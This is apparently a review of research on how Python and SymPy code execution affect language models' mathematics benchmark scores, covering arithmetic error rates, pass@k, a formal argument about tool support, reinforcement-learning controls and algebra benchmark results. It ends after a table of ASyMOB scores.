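# Code execution and symbolic algebra tools in language-model mathematics: effects on scores and on what the scores measure

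## How a language model uses Python and SymPy on a mathematics problem

In code execution, a language model writes a short computer program while working on a problem, other software runs the program, and the model continues from the result. The program is nearly always in Python. For algebra, it often calls SymPy, a free Python library that solves equations and simplifies, differentiates and integrates exact expressions. SymPy is a computer algebra system, like the commercial program Mathematica. Research on combining such software with language models grew rapidly starting in late 2022, and deployed models now often use it for large calculations.

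Language models often score higher on mathematics tests when they can use Python and SymPy. The meaning of a higher score depends on which parts of the work the model does and which parts the software does.

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a short chunk of text such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark, or one or a few digits. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the step. When a model writes that 4,817 × 263 = 1,266,871, it produces the digits by the same process as the words around them.

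### Why long exact calculation goes wrong

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked six models from 2024 and 2025 to add pairs of random numbers of 1 to 100 digits and give only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. Most wrong answers came from either shifting one number sideways before adding or mishandling a carry in a column that sums to exactly 9 or 10. These two mistakes accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 62.9% of GPT-5's.

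Tokenization is part of the difficulty. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so a ten-digit number ends in a single digit, and GPT-5 did better when the length was a multiple of three. The model also writes a sum from left to right, although carries move from right to left, so it has to commit to the leading digit before it has written any of the columns that could change it.

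Longer calculations are also more likely to contain an error. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then all t steps are right with probability p to the power t. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, give the example of 50 additions at 90% accuracy each, which leaves less than a 1% chance of a correct total. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no errors drops to one half. The number is ln(0.5)/ln(p), which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%, so a small improvement per step allows a much longer calculation. They also separate planning (choosing the steps) from execution (carrying them out) by giving models the plan, a running sum over a list of known values. The models still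 failed. In one test without written reasoning, Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models tested, was almost always right on the first step, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns.

Written reasoning repairs much of this, at a price. Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, compared Gemini 3 at its lowest and highest thinking settings. On operands longer than the usual range, accuracy rose from 63.4% to 85.0%, while the model used about 21 times as many tokens per request. (On ordinary lengths accuracy actually fell, from 92.5% to 86.4%.)

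By late 2026 the strongest language models could do most long arithmetic correctly. In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) tested models on 220 problems, made up of sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207. All three got every product right and erred only on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Competition algebra seldom needs numbers nearly that long, so arithmetic slips probably explain little of what code execution adds for a frontier model. This inference rests on a narrow test, which did not cover the bookkeeping needed to expand a long product of polynomials. It also does not extend to smaller models such as Qwen3.5-27B, which got 121 right. Nearly all its failures came from running out of its 32,768 tokens before it reached an answer.

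The remaining errors are hard to spot. GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums looked just like its correct ones. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) reports that the wrong products from a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, were off by only 1.1% on average.

### The execution loop

A code interpreter, for present purposes, is a sandboxed Python environment (one walled off from the rest of the machine) that runs the code a model writes and returns the output to it. It fits the definition of a tool that Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Tools Anyway?*, propose: an interface to a program that runs outside the model, where the model generates the call and its inputs. On a mathematics problem the loop goes like this:

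1. The model writes some reasoning in words, up to a point where a calculation is due.
2. It writes a block of Python. The end of the block signals to the surrounding software that the code is complete, and text generation stops.
3. The software runs the code in the sandbox.
4. The software pastes whatever the code printed, or the error message if it crashed, into the text after the code.
5. The model resumes writing, with the output now among the tokens that its next predictions depend on. It may reason further, write more code, or give its answer.

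The trace is the full record of text, code and outputs. Only the calculation in step 3 is exact. The model generates everything else token by token, and errors can occur wherever one step passes to the next. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually added its numbers with a short script and did far better than the models without one, but it still made errors because it sometimes ran no code or miscopied the sum that the code had returned.

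Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, describe the loop in reasoning models, which write long deliberations before they answer. In their version, variables and functions persist from one code block to the next, as in a notebook, and the model can make at most 15 calls per attempt. They found that DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, wasted effort in two ways. It tended to work through a calculation in words before turning to code, and it often recalculated by hand a value that Python had already computed. Inserting one sentence about using Python at the start of its reasoning raised the share of problems on which it ran code from 50% to 90%.

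### Three formats

In text-only reasoning, the model plans the solution and carries out the steps itself in writing, without running any code.

In program-aided prompting, which dates from November 2022, the model writes one program, the interpreter runs it once, and the printed result is the answer. The model never sees that result. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, on a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. Codex scored 65.6% when it reasoned in text and 72.0% when it wrote programs. Gao and colleagues then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. The text score fell to 23.1%, while the program score fell only to 61.2%. They also compared the written reasoning on the small-number and large-number versions of 25 questions. In 16 of them it was nearly identical, so the model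 was still planning the solution the same way but getting the arithmetic wrong. The size of the gap doesn't apply to current models or tests, because Codex and GSM8K are long out of date and the large numbers made only the arithmetic harder. But the experiment separates arithmetic from planning unusually clearly.

Chen and colleagues published the same idea within weeks and applied it to algebra. In one of their examples, an interest problem leads to a cubic equation. Codex gave a wrong root when it reasoned in text. When it wrote a program instead, it named the unknown, built the equation from named parts and passed it to SymPy's solve function. They also found that a program's output may not be enough to answer the question. For a problem about two trains, the program returned 2.05, the number of hours until they meet, but the answer options were clock times. They had to prompt the model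 a second time to convert 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. into one of the options.

Tool-integrated reasoning includes that second round by design. The model alternates written steps with code and reads each output before continuing, as in the loop above. Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) trained open models to work this way in *ToRA*. Some systems are intermediate. *SymCode* (2025), for example, has the model write the whole solution as a single SymPy script, but returns error messages so that the model can repair the code.

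### Numerical and symbolic computation

Python can calculate numerically or symbolically. Numerical computation uses decimal approximations, usually to about 16 significant digits. It is fast and nearly always produces a result, but 0.1 + 0.2 prints as 0.30000000000000004, and the digits alone don't show whether a result is exactly 14 or only very close. Symbolic computation keeps √2 as √2 and one third as a fraction, so its results are exact. However, expressions can grow to many lines, and some equations have no solution in radicals for SymPy to find.

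Models need instructions on when to use exact values and when to use decimals. *NeuReasoner* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a coding assistant to prefer exact methods, to enter one tenth as a ratio of integers, and to convert symbolic results with evalf when the problem requires a decimal.

### One problem, three ways

An example problem is to find the sum of the squares of the roots of x³ − 7x + 5 = 0. The answer is 14.

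A model working in text can solve the problem quickly with Vieta's formulas, which give the sums and products of the roots from the coefficients. If the roots are a, b and c, then a + b + c = 0 because there is no x² term, and ab + bc + ca = −7 from the coefficient of x. Since a² + b² + c² = (a + b + c)² − 2(ab + bc + ca), the sum of the squares is 0 + 14 = 14. The arithmetic is trivial, but the model has to come up with the identity and get the signs right.

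The numerical route finds the roots and squares them:

```python
import numpy as np
r = np.roots([1, 0, -7, 5])
print(sum(r**2))
```

The roots are about −2.949, 0.783 and 2.166. With these rounded values, the sum of the squares would be 14.001, but Python keeps many more digits and prints 14 to within a tiny error. This method needs no algebraic identity, but the model must translate the equation into a list of coefficients, including the zero for the missing x² term, and recognise the printed decimal as the integer 14. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter "faithfully executes a wrong program". If the model leaves out the zero, for example, the list describes x² − 7x + 5, and the program runs without an error and prints 39.

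For an exact result there is an obvious program and a good one. The obvious one asks SymPy to solve the cubic. It has three real roots, none of them rational, and the formula for such roots runs through cube roots of complex numbers, so the output is three long expressions whose squares still need simplifying. The good one asks for the sum directly:

```python
from sympy import symbols, RootSum, Lambda
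x = symbols('x')
print(RootSum(x**3 - 7*x + 5, Lambda(x, x**2)))
```

This prints 14 exactly, because SymPy applies Vieta's formulas internally. The library now supplies the mathematical idea that the text solution needed, and the model has to know that such a function exists and that it suits the question.

On this problem, code only provides a check. It is more useful if the problem asks for the sum of the twelfth powers of the roots. Every root satisfies x³ = 7x − 5, so each power sum is 7 times the one two places back minus 5 times the one three places back, and ten such steps lead from the first few sums to 442,973. A model can do these steps in text, but it could make a mistake at any of them. In Python, the calculation takes a short loop, or the same SymPy call with the exponent changed. Rounding the roots to three decimals before computing this sum gives an error of about 300.

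### SymPy as a checker, and how the scores work

Many grading scripts also use SymPy to check answers. A script has to accept 2√2 when the reference answer is √8, or 0.5 when it is 1/2, and comparing the answers as strings would reject both. These scripts instead parse both answers with SymPy and test whether they are equal. Gou and colleagues graded their models this way. The script runs after the attempt is over, even for text-only attempts, so when a paper mentions SymPy in its evaluation, the model did not necessarily have access to it.

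Four test sets come up repeatedly in the comparisons that follow:

- MATH: 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects that include algebra, intermediate algebra and geometry. MATH500 is a 500-problem selection.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, two papers of 15 problems a year, where every answer is an integer from 0 to 999.
- OlympiadBench: about 8,500 olympiad-level problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese, some with diagrams.
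- Omni-MATH: 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, graded by difficulty.

Final-answer accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's last stated answer matches the reference. Lucky guesses and correct answers from faulty arguments get full credit. One year of AIME has 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore averaged over 16 attempts at each AIME problem and four attempts at each problem in the larger sets.

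Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If c of n attempts are correct, the usual estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 4 correct out of 16, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 73%. The higher figure reflects what the model is able to solve, but a user who can't tell correct attempts from wrong ones will still get a correct answer only 25% of the time on average.

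Tool gain is the score with the interpreter minus the score without it, for the same model on the same problems. In *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that their 7-billion-parameter model scored 83.6 on MATH in text and 85.3 with Python, a tool gain of 1.7 points. The gain can be negative, and it depends as much on the test setup (the prompt, the tools, the limits on calls, time and tokens, and the answer checking) as on the model.

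A higher score with a tool does not show why the tool helped. Exact calculation is the obvious candidate, and Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to isolate its effect. They used a calculator to correct the equations in Codex's written solutions, which raised its GSM8K score from 63.1% to 65.4%. When Codex wrote whole programs instead, it scored 71.6%. At face value, most of the gain came from something other than correct arithmetic, though they attribute the calculator's small effect to a rigid matching step that missed many of the equations.

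Search may also explain some of the gain. AIME answers run from 0 to 999, so a program that can test one value can try all thousand. Code can also check an answer that the model reached in words, as the numerical roots check the 14 above. Writing a program may also help the model plan, because it has to name every quantity and state every relation. If so, some of the gain should remain even if nobody runs the code. How much exact calculation, search, checking and planning each contribute to a higher score is an empirical question.

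## The formal argument that running code extends what a model can solve, and its test

By the earlier formula for compounding errors, a model that gets each step of a calculation right 99.5% of the time will complete 200 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. With five independent attempts, it has about a 90% chance of getting at least one right, so errors at this rate make the model unreliable but still able to solve the problem. At 2,000 steps, only about one attempt in 22,600 is right, so retrying helps little.

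Running the calculation in an interpreter removes these errors. It is less clear whether this only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, or lets it solve problems it would otherwise never solve. Pass@k helps to separate these possibilities, because reliability matters less as k grows.

These figures assume that steps fail independently and at a constant rate. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes instead that errors arise because the model's attention becomes more diffuse as the reasoning gets deeper. Fine-tuning should recover at least 5 percentage points of accuracy if individual steps are the weak point, but less than 3 if attention is. Long calculations in text go wrong on either account, but the attention account makes a stronger case for tools because fine-tuning would not fix the problem.

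### Support and the random oracle

Lin and Xu (2025) argue in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* that tools extend what a model can solve, and they offer a proof. They start from a limit on reinforcement learning, the method used to train most reasoning models. During training, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and an algorithm makes the successful attempts more likely. A solution that the model has no chance of writing never receives a reward, so the model can't learn it this way. Lin and Xu take this limit, known as the "invisible leash", from earlier work by Wu and colleagues.

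The proof uses two definitions. The support of a model on a problem is the set of all trajectories that the model has a nonzero probability of producing. The empirical support at a threshold ε contains only the trajectories with a probability of at least ε.

Plain support is a very weak notion because a language model gives every token some positive probability at every step. Unless the software discards unlikely tokens, the support includes every text that fits within the length limit, even texts that no one would ever see the model write. The threshold is meant to fix this, but it applies to exact texts, and any exact long text is improbable. A 1,000-token solution in which each token had a 90% chance of coming next has a probability of about 10^(−46). Pass@k measures the total probability of all the texts that reach the right answer, which is what users care about, so it doesn't test the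 theorem directly.

The theorem states that, for some threshold ε and some family of problems, the empirical support of the text model is a strict subset of the empirical support of the tool model. To show that the tool model has something extra, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary black box from cryptography. For each new input, the box returns a string of m random bits, and it returns the same string whenever it gets the same input again. The problem is to state the box's output for an input x. A model with access to the box makes one call and copies the result. A model without access has to guess, and it succeeds with probability 2^(−m). If y is a correct trajectory, p its probability under the tool model and q its probability under the text model, then

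q(y) = p(y) × 2^(−m).

With m = 20, the text model's chance is about a millionth of the tool model's. For a large enough m, some threshold falls between the two chances.

This is correct, but it shows only that a model can't guess an unknown output. Nothing in the question helps to work out what the oracle will return, so a brilliant mathematician without access to it would do no better than the text model. The answer to a competition problem, by contrast, follows from the question. Lin and Xu describe the oracle as an idealisation of real hash functions such as SHA-256, but a model could in principle compute SHA-256 in text, through 64 rounds of additions and bit shifts. The obstacle would then be compounding error again, which is usually much milder than having to guess the output. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the chance of getting through 200 steps without a mistake is about the same as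 the chance of guessing one and a half random bits, and for 2,000 steps it is about the same as for guessing 14. At 99.99%, the model would get through 2,000 steps 82% of the time.

The other half of the proof has a gap. Lin and Xu point out that a model with a tool can choose not to use it, so it can write anything that the text model can write. That works for plain support, which includes any output with positive probability, but the theorem uses a threshold ε. Suppose that ε is 1% and that the text model writes a short solution 2% of the time. Given an interpreter, the model uses code in 60% of its attempts and otherwise behaves as before. It now writes the solution only 0.8% of the time, which is below ε, so the solution is no longer in its empirical support. Choosing the threshold and the family of problems carefully would probably fix the proof, since the theorem claims only that some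 such pair exists. But the theorem would still imply nothing about a particular model on AIME, where the score falls if the new attempts with code do worse than the text attempts they replace.

The gap would matter less if the two models had the same weights and the same prompt. They would then write identical text up to the first call, and every attempt without code would be equally likely from both. In practice the tool model gets different instructions and usually different training, and the instructions alone can lower its score. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, offered Python to Qwen3-30B-Thinking on BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition-style problems. The model made almost no calls, yet its pass@4 fell from 79% to 68%.

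The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites Lin and Xu as proving that tools break "inherent capability ceilings", a much broader claim than their proof supports.

### Token cost and feasible support

Lin and Xu also argue that a program can describe a very long calculation in a few lines, while a model working in text has to write the calculation out. This second argument is closer to real mathematics than their first.

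Two trajectories belong to the same strategy if they solve the problem with the same core algorithm. A strategy is in a model's feasible support under a budget of B tokens if the model has a positive probability of producing at least one trajectory that follows it and uses no more than B tokens. The count includes the prompt, everything the model writes, and all the tool's inputs and outputs. The theorem states that, for any budget, there are problems large enough that some strategy is feasible with the tool but not in text, while every strategy feasible in text remains feasible with the tool.

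One of Lin and Xu's examples is a loop that checks every number from 1 to 10 million. The program takes a few dozen tokens, and making the range larger adds almost nothing. If a model wrote out each check in ten tokens, it would need 100 million tokens, and the models in their experiments had 16,384. Another is a system of 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, which Python can solve with one call to a numerical library. Solving it by hand with Gaussian elimination, the standard method, takes hundreds of millions of operations on a million coefficients.

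The linear system is a weaker example than it looks, because the program needs the coefficients. If they are in the problem statement, they count towards the budget, and a million of them would use it up before the model wrote anything. The short program is possible only if a rule generates the coefficients, for instance if the entry in row i and column j is 1/(i + j). The budget also doesn't count running time. A program that tries every subset of 100 numbers is only a few lines long, but it would have to try about 10^30 subsets.

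A more serious objection is that a model that can't carry out one strategy in text may still solve the problem with another. For example, a model can't feasibly check every integer up to 10 million in text to count those divisible by 7 but not by 5. But it can subtract the 285,714 multiples of 35 from the 1,428,571 multiples of 7 to get 1,142,857. Competition problems nearly always have a short solution of this kind, because their setters write them for people without computers. An interpreter gives a model that misses the short solution a second way to reach the answer. That is a good reason to expect higher scores, but the size of the increase depends on how often the model misses the short solution and how often a search would succeed. Neither follows from the theorem.

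Measured savings in tokens are far smaller than these examples might suggest. Li and colleagues, whose work on DeepSeek-R1's coding habits was discussed earlier, trained smaller models on solutions with inserted hints to switch to Python when a calculation got tedious and to stop rechecking Python's results by hand. Compared with reasoning in text, token use fell by about 30% for a 32-billion-parameter model and 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Some of that saving probably came from less rechecking. In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) saw average responses shrink from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000 as a model learned to use an interpreter. Presumably most of the tokens in a competition solution are used for reasoning that code doesn't replace.

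### Reinforcement learning with an interpreter

Lin and Xu tested their argument on a model that they had trained with reinforcement learning. In a common version of the method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, say eight, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each attempt:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

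Training raises the probability of the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. If two of the eight attempts are right, each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is how the invisible leash works in practice, since the model can't learn from a problem it never solves.

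With an interpreter, each attempt runs through the execution loop described earlier. When the algorithm updates the model, it normally skips the tokens the interpreter returned, as Jiang, Lu and colleagues explain in *VERLTOOL* (2025). The model didn't generate them, and training on them can make learning unstable. The reward often depends only on the final answer. Feng and colleagues, for instance, gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no extra credit for code that ran.

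Rewarding code use directly can destabilize training. Lin and Xu tried a bonus for calling Python earlier because their model tended to reason in text and call it only near the end. When every attempt in a group was right, the reward for correctness cancelled out and only the bonus was left, so about half of the correct attempts got a negative advantage for calling Python later than average. Training soon collapsed. They then added a small, capped bonus after computing the advantage, which kept the advantage positive for correct attempts. On AIME25, the first call moved from around token 4,000 to around token 1,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy stayed about the same, so using code earlier and more often brought this model no measurable gain beyond what it already got from the interpreter.

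### The pass@k experiment

Lin and Xu used Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. They trained it with an interpreter on 10,000 problems drawn at random from a public set, going through the set three times. They tested it on AIME24, AIME25 and Omni-MATH-512, the 512 hardest Omni-MATH problems whose answers a script can check reliably. The models had up to 256 attempts at each problem. The table gives pass@k in percent, with the tool model first and the text model second.

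| Attempts (k) | AIME24 | AIME25 | Omni-MATH-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 8 | 88.3 / 80.5 | 87.9 / 72.6 | 68.7 / 51.5 |
| 64 | 93.1 / 86.5 | 95.0 / 79.8 | 78.0 / 62.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

On Omni-MATH-512, one attempt with the tool solved about as many problems as eight attempts in text, and eight attempts with the tool solved slightly more than 256 attempts in text. If the interpreter had only made the model more reliable, the text model should have caught up after many attempts, but it didn't. With the tool, 79 of the 512 problems (15.4%) became solvable and 9 (1.8%) stopped being solvable, a split that chance alone is very unlikely to produce.

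The AIME results are much weaker evidence. At 256 attempts, the tool model's lead is two problems on AIME24 and three on AIME25. Guessing is also a concern, because a single lucky answer among the 256 attempts counts as a solved problem. Someone who made 256 random guesses among the thousand possible AIME answers would hit the right one 23% of the time. Models don't guess at random, and *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found valid reasoning behind most of the correct answers in a sample of outputs from a similar experiment.

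On Omni-MATH-512, the text model's score was still rising at 256 attempts, so Lin and Xu's results don't establish the "capability ceiling" that they say the tool breaks. Doubling the attempts from 128 to 256 added 2.6 points to the text model's score and 1.9 to the tool model's. The gap between them narrowed from 17 points at 8 attempts to 14 at 256. At that pace the text model would need far more attempts to catch up, so the tool's practical advantage is large. But the experiment stopped at 256 attempts, so it can't show that the 79 problems were impossible for the text model.

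### Problems that do not look computational

To test whether an interpreter helps only on problems that amount to a calculation or a search, Lin and Xu had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the "algorithmic friendliness" of each Omni-MATH-512 problem from 1 to 5. The model read each problem together with the idea of its solution. A rating of 5 means the problem is a textbook exercise for a standard algorithm, 3 means a program is useful only after a significant mathematical insight, and 1 means the problem is fundamentally abstract. Most problems fell in the middle of the scale.

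The tool model's lead was largest on the problems rated 4 or 5. On those rated 2.5 or lower, it still led by about 9 points at 256 attempts. Lin and Xu take this as evidence that the model uses code for more than calculation, for example to explore a problem and test conjectures.

However, the rating describes the intended solution, and code may offer another way to reach the answer. Every problem in the set has a final answer that a script can check, even those that call for a proof. Suppose a problem asks for the largest constant that makes an inequality true. Proving the answer may take a page of abstract argument, but a program that tries many cases will often suggest the constant, and stating it earns full credit. So the 9 points are good evidence that code helps find answers to abstract problems, but weak evidence that it helps with the insight the rubric was meant to capture. The ratings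 are also fairly rough, because they come from a single model and were not checked against human judgement.

Results outside mathematics fit the simpler expectation better. *E-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models on multi-step tasks in product scenarios. Code execution helped most with filtering, collecting and aggregating data, and less with judging exact boundaries or working out which steps depended on others. These tasks differ too much from olympiad problems for the results to refute Lin and Xu, but the results give some reason to doubt that the benefit is as general in other domains.

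### Tool access or training?

The pass@k gap between the tool model and the text model may reflect the effect of training as well as that of the interpreter. The tool model had been trained with reinforcement learning, whereas Lin and Xu label the text model simply as Qwen3-8B. They did train a text-only version with the same algorithm and show its AIME25 accuracy during training, but the pass@k curves appear to use the original model.

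One could reply that text-only reinforcement learning tends not to raise pass@k at large k. Deng and colleagues compared 7-billion-parameter models from successive stages of training on 60 AIME problems, with 640 attempts at each. The reinforcement-learning stage did not improve pass@k, and the resulting model failed on more problems than the one it started from. If Qwen3-8B behaves the same way, a trained text model would have done no better than the original at 256 attempts, and the comparison at that k is fair. The reply doesn't apply to a single attempt, where reinforcement learning usually does raise the score, so training could account for much of the 15-point gap on Omni-MATH-512 at k = 1.

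The reply also assumes that training with a tool is like training in text. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* that it isn't. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool and tested it on 100 questions in which the second search depended on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 5 questions that the original could not, and lost 1. On 100 MATH-500 problems without tools, it gained 3 and lost 3. The 5-to-1 split could easily be chance, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, that trained models stayed ahead of the originals as the number of attempts grew. They tested four interactive tasks, which included coding and database queries but not mathematics.

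Zhu and colleagues also found a plausible reason. The trained model recovered from mistakes more often than the original, although its next step at a typical point in a task was no better. On the coding task, it succeeded from 38.5% of the positions that followed an error, against 22.9% for the original model. Recovery takes extra turns, and when the limit on turns was tight, the trained models' lead shrank and sometimes reversed. An interpreter gives a model error messages to recover from, so something similar may happen in mathematics, but this is an untested guess.

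The most direct control in mathematics comes from Deng and colleagues. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B and models trained from it on AIME24 and AIME25 in four conditions: untrained in text, untrained with code, trained in text and trained with code. Code raised pass@k, and as k grew, the untrained models caught up with the trained ones or overtook them. These results support Lin and Xu's main conclusion about tools, but suggest that code extends what the model can solve even before any reinforcement learning. However, Qwen2.5-Math-7B is older and weaker than Qwen3-8B, and the version trained with code had its own training recipe.

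A smaller experiment separates the two effects more cleanly. Xu and Wang (2026), in *Learning to Use Tools*, worked with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Their only tool was a calculator. They used the same reinforcement-learning settings and number of steps with and without it, and tested on 1,024 new puzzles. With the calculator, the trained model scored 56.6% at one attempt and 74.0% at sixteen. Without it, the scores were 50.6% and 66.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the calculator model had scored only 35.8% at one attempt, but it already reached 73.7% at sixteen. Training therefore added about 21 points at one attempt and almost nothing at sixteen. (A different algorithm, which skips the groups where all attempts are right or all are wrong, got sixteen attempts up to 76.6%.)

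Even here, some of the gain attributed to the calculator may have another cause. The worked examples that taught the model to use the calculator also corrected arithmetic mistakes in the original examples, so the calculator model started from better data. Xu and Wang show a puzzle with the numbers 99, 11, 46 and 48 and the target 44. The trained text model failed it in all sixteen attempts, and the trained calculator model solved it in four. In the successful attempt they print, the model found (99 − 11)/(48 − 46) in text and called the calculator only to confirm it.

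Other studies also train their text-only controls, but they report only single-attempt accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on worked examples with code, then gave it 400 steps of reinforcement learning with an interpreter. It reached 67.0% on AIME24 and 49.3% on AIME25. The text control, which had its own worked examples and more than 1,000 steps of training, reached 40.0% and 36.7%. Training on the worked examples with code but without reinforcement learning gave 40.9% and 34.5%, so most of the single-attempt gain depended on reinforcement learning with the interpreter. *ToRL* (Li, Zou and Liu, 2025) omits the worked examples. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% on AIME24, 14 points more than a version trained without the tool. *SimpleTIR* (2025) also starts from a base model, but its main contribution is a way to keep such training stable.

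These 2025 results come from models that are now well behind, but newer models show a similar pattern at higher scores. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-Thinking to use Python. On BeyondAIME, the original model scored 65.9% without Python, while the trained model scored 71.0% without it and 82.5% with it. A comparison like Lin and Xu's, between the original model without Python and the trained model with it, would show a gain of 16.6 points, but the trained model gains 5.1 of those points even without Python. On HMMT25, another competition set, the gain would be 16.9 points, including 6.1 that the trained model gains without Python.

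Switching off the tool in a tool-trained model isn't a perfect control either. When Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model only on solutions with code, its text-only accuracy on BeyondAIME fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Without an interpreter, it kept writing programs and made up their outputs, often until it ran out of tokens. Comparing that model's scores with and without the tool would have greatly exaggerated the tool's value. They avoided most of the damage by including solutions without code in the training data.

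Together, the controls make it likely that the interpreter accounts for a good part of Lin and Xu's gap at 256 attempts, and that training accounts for a substantial part of their gap at one attempt. A direct check for Qwen3-8B would be to give the original, untrained model an interpreter and 256 attempts at the same 512 problems.

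## Algebra scores with and without code

In the largest paired test on symbolic problems such as integrals and differential equations, an interpreter doubled the score of an older model, GPT-4o, but left the scores of the strongest models unchanged or lowered them. Because SymPy was written for algebra, an interpreter ought to help more with these problems than with competition problems that need a clever idea.

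### How ASyMOB builds its problems

The enlarged version of *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025), published at the ICML conference in 2026, starts from 100 seed problems: 30 on integrals, 23 on differential equations, 22 on series, 15 on limits and 10 on hypergeometric functions (a broad family of functions defined by power series). The problems have almost no text, so solving them doesn't require turning a story into equations.

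From these seeds they generated 35,368 variants. One seed asks for the limit of (2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²) as x goes to 0, which is e^(1/4). They vary it in three ways:

- A symbolic change inserts letters. The problem becomes the limit of A·(2 tan(Bx/2)/(Bx))^(3C/(Bx)²), and the answer A·e^(C/4). Setting every letter to 1 gives back the seed.
- A numeric change puts whole numbers of up to ten digits in place of the letters. With 17, 91 and 57, the answer is 17·e^(57/4).
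- An equivalence change replaces letters with complicated expressions that equal 1, so the answer stays e^(1/4). An easy one is sin²(−Ax) + cos²(Ax). A hard one is sinh(log(Ax + √(A²x² + 1)))/(Ax).

The changes are meant to keep the solution method the same. For example, the integral of x²eˣ can be changed to that of x²e^(Fx), because both need integration by parts. Changing x² to x^(2B) is not allowed, because the answer then involves the incomplete gamma function, which a student who can solve the original may never have seen.

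The models often failed the numeric variant of a problem when they could solve the symbolic one, even though they only had to substitute the numbers at the end. In the first version of the benchmark, which had 17,092 problems, DeepSeek-R1 solved 39.4% of the symbolic variants and 28.7% of the numeric ones. This looks like a failure that an interpreter should fix.

### The two prompts and the answer check

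Shalyt and colleagues gave each model with a built-in interpreter one attempt at every problem under each of two prompts. In the code prompt, which begins "Please use Python to solve the following question", they told the model to run the program internally without showing it. In the no-code prompt, they told the model to work manually, using its internal reasoning.

The first prompt is an instruction to use code. A model that only has access to an interpreter can skip it on problems that look easier to solve in text, and Lin and Xu's theorem that tools extend the set of feasible solutions depends on tool use being optional. ASyMOB therefore measures the effect of requiring code, which may well be smaller than the effect of making it available.

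Like the grading scripts described earlier, ASyMOB's answer check has to accept equal answers in different forms. One seed asks for y as a function of x, given log₂x − 2 log₂y = 2. The answer is √x/2, but Mathematica returns e raised to the power (log x − 2 log 2)/2, which is equal. The problem comes from OlympiadBench, where a stray comma in the reference answer would make an automatic checker reject correct answers. Shalyt and colleagues convert each answer to a SymPy expression, using a language model if the usual conversion fails, and then compare it with the reference in two ways. SymPy tries to simplify both expressions to the same form, and a numerical test evaluates both at five sets of random values. An answer counts as correct if it passes either test.

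Using a second test alongside SymPy's simplifier is sensible, because the simplifier is too weak to rely on alone, but the method still leaves some answers unscored. The conversion to SymPy failed for 3.9% of the extracted answers, and neither test could settle 2.4% of the rest. Shalyt and colleagues left both groups out of the scores, although most of the answers that failed to convert were probably wrong. If one prompt produced more of these failures than the other, the comparison could be off by a few points.

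### The scores

The table gives the percentage of all variants that each model solved. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 answer without extended reasoning, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are reasoning models. All five date from 2024 or 2025.

| Model | With code | Without code | Tool gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.3 | 16.8 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 58.1 | 54.9 | +3.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.2 | 48.9 | −2.7 |
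| o4-mini | 76.1 | 78.1 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.5 | 78.5 | −9.0 |

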